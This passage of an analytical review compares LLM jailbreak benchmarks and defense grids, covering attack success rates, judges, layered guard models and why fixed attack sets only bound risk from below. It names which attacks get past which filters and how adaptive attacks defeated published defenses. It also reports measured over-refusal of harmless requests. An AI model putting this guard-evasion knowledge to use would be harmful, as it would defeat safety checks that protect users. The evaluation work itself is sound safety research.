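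MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, its judge's measured error rates and overall results, and it offers authorized auditors and researchers access to the rest. So far, this has included a review of the attack code by one of its member organizations. That review is a useful check, but a weaker one than a review by critics with no connection to the project. The protection against tuning is also incomplete, because the attacks are built from 264 harmful requests taken from a public practice set.

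Readers have to take much of the benchmark on trust. MLCommons's rules exclude from testing any model used to create the attacks. After the test runs, Maple and colleagues discovered that Qwen2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested, had been used to write the prompts for one attack. They disclosed the overlap and calculated that it couldn't have changed the model's grade. Outsiders couldn't have discovered it themselves because the list of attacks is secret. Outsiders can see that the judge's published error rates contradict the benchmark's results, but they can't resolve the contradiction without access to the responses and the judge.

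In ACM's terms, the three projects make different kinds of checking possible:

| Project | What an outside team can do |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Reproduce the verdicts from the saved responses, and try the same prompts on other models |
| Jailbreak Foundry | Reproduce runs of the rebuilt attacks while the target model remains available |
| MLCommons | Reproduce the results only with authorized access; otherwise, attempt to replicate them with its own attacks and judge |

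An unauthorized team that tried to replicate the MLCommons results and got different attack success rates wouldn't know whether the difference came from the attacks, the judge or an error in the original result. Open release is therefore much better for checking a published number, though private prompts are better at keeping a benchmark informative about future models if they stay private.

These aims conflict less if a benchmark replaces its prompts regularly. MLCommons could keep the current set private and publish older sets along with the judge's verdicts, leaving out the most dangerous categories. Outsiders could then check past results while developers still faced unfamiliar prompts. Attacks that still work on models with downloadable weights could be misused, so they would need controlled access for longer.

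## What completed grids found, and why they disagree

Comparing one grid with another is a way to check results without access to private prompts. But the completed grids differ in almost every part of their design:

| Grid | What it tested | Requests | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaBench, by Shen and colleagues | 49 models, 19 attacks, 9 defenses | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o, counting only a score of 10 out of 10 | Defenses cut ASRs by about a third to a half |
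| Jailbreak Foundry, by Fang and colleagues | 10 models, 30 attacks, no defenses | AdvBench, an early set of harmful requests | GPT-4o, yes or no | ASRs depend heavily on the pairing of model and attack |
| CASCADE, by Luo and Han | 6 models and 19 attacks, then 2 models, 5 attacks and 41 defense settings | 100 from JailbreakBench | HarmBench's classifier | The recommended defenses cut ASRs by 87% to 97% |
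| MLCommons v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | 8 models, 11 attacks, no defenses | 264 from MLCommons's own safety benchmark | A group of language models | Unsafe responses rise from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack |

PandaBench looks by far the largest. Its 49 models, 19 attacks and 10 defense settings, counting "no defense" as one, would form 9,310 cells, but Shen and colleagues don't say that they ran them all. Fang and colleagues report all 300 combinations of their attacks and models, and leave defenses to future work.

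Luo and Han ran 114 cells without defenses. They then tested five of the attacks on two of the models under 41 defense settings, 33 within a single stage and 8 that combine stages, which added 410 cells. A full grid of the same attacks, models and defense settings would have 4,788 cells.

Outsiders can't tell which combinations of attack and request MLCommons ran, because Maple and colleagues keep the assignment secret and replaced invalid prompts with ones from other attacks in the same category. They also dropped a twelfth attack because the judge couldn't handle it.

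TeleAI-Safety, the system by Chen and colleagues, is really two smaller grids, because only its cells for Vicuna 7B include defenses.

### GPT-4o at under 3% and at 74.5%

The largest disagreement concerns GPT-4o without any added defense. Its ASR is under 3% in PandaBench and averages 74.5% in Jailbreak Foundry. The two tests compare as follows:

| | PandaBench | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|
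| Attacks | 19, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | 30, including 18 from 2025 |
| Model that writes the attack prompts | Llama 3.1 8B for every attack that adapts its prompts | Follows each original paper where possible |
| Tries per request | Unclear | Follows each original paper |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Success | Only a score of 10 out of 10 | A yes from the judge |
| Requests | JailbreakBench | AdvBench |

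The two attack sets share only three attacks: PAIR, DeepInception (a fixed template that wraps the request in fiction) and an attack that puts requests in the past tense. Both sets also include an attack called AIM, but in one set it is a role-play template and in the other it encodes the request.

Jailbreak Foundry's set also favors attacks that work on GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues tried to match a published GPT-4o result for 19 of the 30 attacks, and their reproductions of those 19 averaged 88%. An attack that failed on GPT-4o would have been harder to publish in 2024 or 2025. PandaBench includes five role-play templates from a public website, and developers have had years to train against them.

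CASCADE shows how much the choice of attacks can change the results when the requests and the judge stay the same. In Luo and Han's tests, GPT-4o's ASR ranges from 0% to 98% across 19 attacks, with a mean of 31%. The five attacks that transfer optimized prompts from other models and the three role-play templates together average 8%. The four attacks that disguise the request and the four that use a language model to write prompts together average 59%. The second group had larger query budgets, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since more tries raised the ASR of plain requests to GPT-4o by only a few points.

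PandaBench contains many attacks of the first kind and Jailbreak Foundry many of the second, which probably explains much of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because their results also differ for an attack they share, the past-tense attack on GPT-4o. PandaBench's 19 ASRs average less than 3%, so if the average weights each attack equally, none of them can exceed 57% (19 × 3%). Fang and colleagues got 83.9% when they reproduced the attack, using requests from JailbreakBench, as PandaBench does. The two results therefore differ by at least about 27 points.

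The number of tries could account for this. The reproduction allows up to 20 rewrites of each request and stops at the first success. If all requests were equally difficult, a 9% success rate per try would give about 84% over 20 independent tries. The average rate would have to be higher if difficulty varied. Shen and colleagues don't state how many rewrites they allowed. If they allowed only one, an ASR well below 57% would be unsurprising.

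The attacker model may also explain some of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B throughout so that differences between attacks come from their design rather than from the model that writes the prompts. This makes the comparison fair, but a small model may write weaker prompts than those in the original papers. TAP, which searches for prompts with an attacker model and a judge, reached 86% on GPT-4o in Jailbreak Foundry's reproduction and 36% in CASCADE. Luo and Han replaced GPT-4 with the smaller gpt-oss-20b as TAP's search judge, though the requests and the final judge also differed between the two studies.

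PandaBench's rule for counting an attack as successful probably lowers its figure further. Luo and Han sent the same 100 requests to GPT-4o with no attack, and HarmBench's classifier marked about 5% of the responses as harmful, which is higher than PandaBench's average across 19 attacks. PandaBench's judge may not count partly harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier counts, or the attacks may make GPT-4o more likely to refuse than plain requests do. The second effect does occur with some attacks, since all three role-play templates in CASCADE scored 0% on GPT-4o.

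Differences between the requests seem to matter less. Fang and colleagues reproduced 19 attacks on GPT-4o. The 6 they tested with JailbreakBench's requests averaged 86%, and the 13 they tested with AdvBench averaged 89%. The two groups contain different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of an effect near 70 points.

Neither paper contains enough detail to divide the gap among these causes. A small experiment could do much of this by running the past-tense attack on one version of GPT-4o with each attacker model (Llama 3.1 8B and the original), saving all 20 tries, and applying both success rules to the same responses. Comparing the ASR after the first try with the ASR after all 20 would show the effect of retries without changing any other part of the test.

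### Why one average hides failures

In Fang and colleagues' grid, GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks, including TAP and DeepInception, never succeeded. Two versions of JAIL-CON, an attack that mixes two tasks in one prompt, reached 94% and 90%, and a multi-turn attack called AIR reached 78%. A team that tested only TAP, DeepInception and the encoding attack AIM would have reported 0%, while one that tested only AIR and the two versions of JAIL-CON would have reported an average of 87%.

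The open model gpt-oss-120b has a mean attack success rate of 9%, and half of the 30 attacks never worked on it. But one attack, Mousetrap, succeeded on 82% of requests, and another, RTS, on 51%. These two contribute almost half of the model's mean, and the other 28 attacks average 5%. By the mean, gpt-oss-120b looks about three times as safe as GPT-5.1. But an attacker who can choose will use the most successful attack, and by that measure the two models are much closer, at 82% for gpt-oss-120b and 94% for GPT-5.1.

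These are interactions, because the effect of an attack depends on the model. In CASCADE, for example, an attack called Adaptive, which adds an optimized suffix to a fixed template, succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 3 and 2% of requests to Llama 2. DSN, which also uses optimized suffixes, succeeded on 30% for Llama 3 and 97% for Llama 2. Averaged over six models, the two attacks have similar success rates, 59% for Adaptive and 55% for DSN. Luo and Han generated three of DSN's five suffixes on Llama 2 itself, which helps explain its success there. DSN was therefore partly a target-specific attack on Llama 2, but a transfer attack on most of the other models.

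Model capability can produce interactions too. Maple and colleagues point out that a weak model may fail to decode an encoded request and respond harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. A more capable model can decode it and may comply, unless its training covers that encoding. The same attack could therefore have a low ASR on the weakest and strongest models and a high one on those in between.

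Grouping attacks by type doesn't remove the problem. Fang and colleagues report that on GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many variants do better than attacks that revise prompts using the model's replies, with means of 50.9% and 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order is reversed, with 45.0% for sampling and 71.5% for revision. They suggest that some models are more vulnerable to many tries than to step-by-step refinement. But the sampling group has only five attacks, and two of them are the JAIL-CON versions. Without those two, its mean on GPT-5.1 falls to 23.5%, slightly below the revision group's. The sampling group's lead on GPT-5.1 therefore depends on JAIL-CON and is weak evidence about sampling in general.

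A table of every cell avoids this problem. A paper with room for only two numbers per model should report the mean and the highest ASR, and should rerun the cell with the highest ASR because the largest of 30 noisy results is partly due to luck.

### No defense is best on every measure

PandaBench and CASCADE both found that no single defense was best on safety, answer quality and computation at once. Luo and Han list several earlier comparisons, including TeleAI-Safety, that also found no universally best defense.

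In PandaBench, defenses that rewrite the prompt while keeping its meaning were among the most effective. But some defenses lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by up to 25%, and those that query the model several times used up to five times as many tokens. Shen and colleagues recommend paraphrasing the prompt as a compromise. Small open models gained more from added defenses than large closed ones, partly because their ASRs were higher to begin with.

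The choice also depends on the attack. These are some of Luo and Han's results for Vicuna, as any-of-K ASRs:

| Defense | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter on the input | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 on the input | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| WildGuard on the input | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% |
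| Llama Guard 3 on the output | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% | 39% |

The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It stops DSN's optimized suffixes almost completely but does nothing against the other four attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, stops Adaptive and Refusal, which both use fixed templates, but misses ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite each request. Llama Guard 3 works well against every attack except SeqBreak, which hides the request among other tasks. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the perplexity filter if one tested it only against DSN and the other only against SeqBreak.

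Because the defenses fail on different attacks, combining them helps. CASCADE first measured how much each defense, alone or combined with others in the same stage, reduces the quality of ordinary answers. It discarded the worst and tested the rest against five attacks, which Luo and Han had chosen to represent four types. Finally, it combined the preferred defenses across stages. Three sets came out as recommendations:

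| Priority | Defenses | Average cut in ASR | Change in answer quality | Size of the guard models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 input guards, a safety reminder and 3 output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | 2 input guards and 2 output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Memory | 2 input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

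The set with the smallest guards has the largest loss in answer quality, so even these three don't form a simple scale from low compute to good performance. Prompt changes alone were weak defenses. The best of them, which adds examples of refusals and then a safety reminder, cut ASRs by 30.5%, while the same two changes in the opposite order cut them by 21.9%.

The table's columns also come from different models. Luo and Han measured ASR on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because attacks on those models succeed often enough to leave room for improvement. They measured answer quality on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so no model in the main experiment has both figures.

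In the answer-quality set, Adaptive's ASR on Vicuna was 0% with the two input guards alone but 3% with two output guards added. The input guards had already blocked every prompt, and adding guards can't unblock any, so the two results probably come from different settings. The effect on the average is small, but the set is worth retesting before deployment.

A follow-up test measured both safety and quality on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 requests from HarmBench. The security set cut attack success rates by 100% and 96.3% with almost no loss in answer quality, but it blocked about 8% of XSTest's harmless questions. The memory set blocked only 1.2% of them, and neither model refused any without the defenses.

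The remaining ASR for each attack is more informative than the average percentage cut, which can hide a serious failure or exaggerate a trivial one. The memory set cut ASR on Gemini by an average of 84.8%, but ReNeLLM still succeeded on 57% of requests. On GPT-5.4 mini, DSN succeeded on 4 of the 200 requests without a defense and on 1 with the answer-quality set. That counts as a 75% cut, so the one remaining success lowered the average cut over five attacks by 5 points.

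### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons measures something different from the other grids. Maple and colleagues send each harmful request to a model twice, once in plain wording and once rewritten by an attack, with the same settings and judge. The Resilience Gap is the drop in the share of safe responses:

Resilience Gap = safe share for plain requests − safe share under attack

Across the eight models, the unsafe share rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Reporting only the 18.65% as the ASR would have included unsafe responses that the models gave without any attack. The paired design separates those responses from the attack's effect, but it can't remove judge errors that are more common for attacked requests.

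The gap has to be read together with the two unsafe shares it is calculated from. Suppose attacks raise one model's share of unsafe responses from 2% to 12% and another's from 30% to 35%. The second model has half the gap but produces almost three times as many unsafe responses under attack. MLCommons bases its grades on the unsafe share under attack, not the gap.

The unsafe share rose most in categories where models almost always refused the plainly worded requests. It rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The starting figures are imprecise because each is based on 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents 3 responses. The starting rates also don't describe harmful requests in general, because Maple and colleagues kept only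 requests that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, then favored those that most models handled safely.

The average gap depends just as much on which models are in the test. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. The overall mean was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero. The plan was for five models of each size, but two of the smaller ones didn't complete the test. If they had, with the same average gap as the other three, the overall gap would have been about 10 points. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the decrease isn't evidence that models have improved.

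Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet choose between them. The models may not have understood the rewritten requests, the judge may not have understood disguised answers, or the models may have recognized the form of the attack and refused.

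The explanations have different consequences. A failure to understand the request could disappear in a more capable version of the model, and if the judge failed, the negative gap isn't real. Refusing anything that looks like an attack is real protection, but it may miss new forms of attack and block harmless requests. Sending harmless requests through the same attacks, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did, would help to tell the explanations apart. A model that refuses these requests is reacting to the attack's form, while an off-topic answer suggests that it didn't understand.

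The average over attacks also hides large differences. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules and small wording changes were between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% for plain requests. A benchmark with more attacks of these last three kinds would have shown a smaller gap for the same models.

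The use of Qwen2.5 7B as both attacker and target is more serious than the published correction suggests. If R is the model's unsafe share under attack and the affected attack supplies one eleventh of the responses, then removing that attack can lower the share by at most:

R − (11R − 1)/10 = (1 − R)/10

For R = 40%, that is 6 points. But Maple and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 7B as one of three models to compare attack settings and choose the most successful ones. This may have favored settings that work on Qwen for every attack, so removing a single attack doesn't correct for it. They acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap, but they don't estimate by how much. Qwen is one of three small models, so any bias would also affect the 21-point average for that group.

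### Public comparisons by FAR.AI and Cisco

Two public comparisons from 2026 also differ in scope. The AI Security Leaderboard by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, focuses on weapons of mass destruction, explosives and offensive hacking. Maple and colleagues criticize this selection for leaving out harms such as hate and self-harm, which general-purpose chatbots encounter. The narrower scope is reasonable for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, but the two benchmarks may rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

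The networking company Cisco tested both single-turn attacks, which use one message, and multi-turn attacks, which span a conversation. Models ranked differently on the two tests, and changing one reasoning setting moved the ASR by over 40 points. Both findings limit what we can conclude from the other grids. CASCADE and MLCommons contain only single-turn attacks, and only 5 of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry are multi-turn. Luo and Han also turned reasoning off in the target models that offer it, to keep conditions equal, so their ASRs may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

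### Why a fixed attack set gives only a lower bound

Let p(a) be the true probability that attack a succeeds against a system. An attacker who can choose freely will pick the attack with the highest p(a) within their budget and access. A grid tests only some of the attacks that meet those conditions, so:

highest p(a) among all possible attacks ≥ highest p(a) among the tested attacks

Adding an attack can raise the right-hand side but never lower it. Sampling noise or a lenient judge can still make the observed ASR too high, which is a reason to check the most successful cells by hand.

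The bound can be loose, as it was for GPT-4o. PandaBench's figure of under 3% was an average over older attacks. Fang and colleagues later reproduced three attacks that succeeded on every request they tested against GPT-4o. PandaBench's figure may have been correct for the attacks it ran, but it was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

The bound is looser still for defended systems. Luo and Han chose CASCADE's five attacks by how well each type worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. The 97.4% cut in ASR is therefore the benefit against attackers who don't know about the guards or don't change their methods. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defenses by adapting their attacks, so the benefit against a skilled attacker could plausibly be much smaller.

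Near-zero results are the hardest to interpret. Luo and Han left the strongest closed models out of their main tests because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs, which left too little to measure. A fixed set of attacks can't distinguish a model that resists nearly everything from one that resists only the attacks its developer has already seen. It can't establish a ranking either, because the highest ASR it measures is only a lower bound. If one system's highest ASR is 5% and another's is 20%, an untested attack could reverse the order.

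A fixed set of attacks is still useful. A high ASR on it proves that a system has a weakness. Running the same attacks on each new version of a model shows whether an old weakness has returned. The results also describe the risk from people who copy published attacks without improving them, who may be a large share of real attackers. To support claims about skilled attackers, researchers need to add new attacks regularly and adapt some of them to each defense. They also need to report results for the old and new sets separately, so that a rise in ASR caused by new attacks isn't mistaken for a decline in the model's safety.
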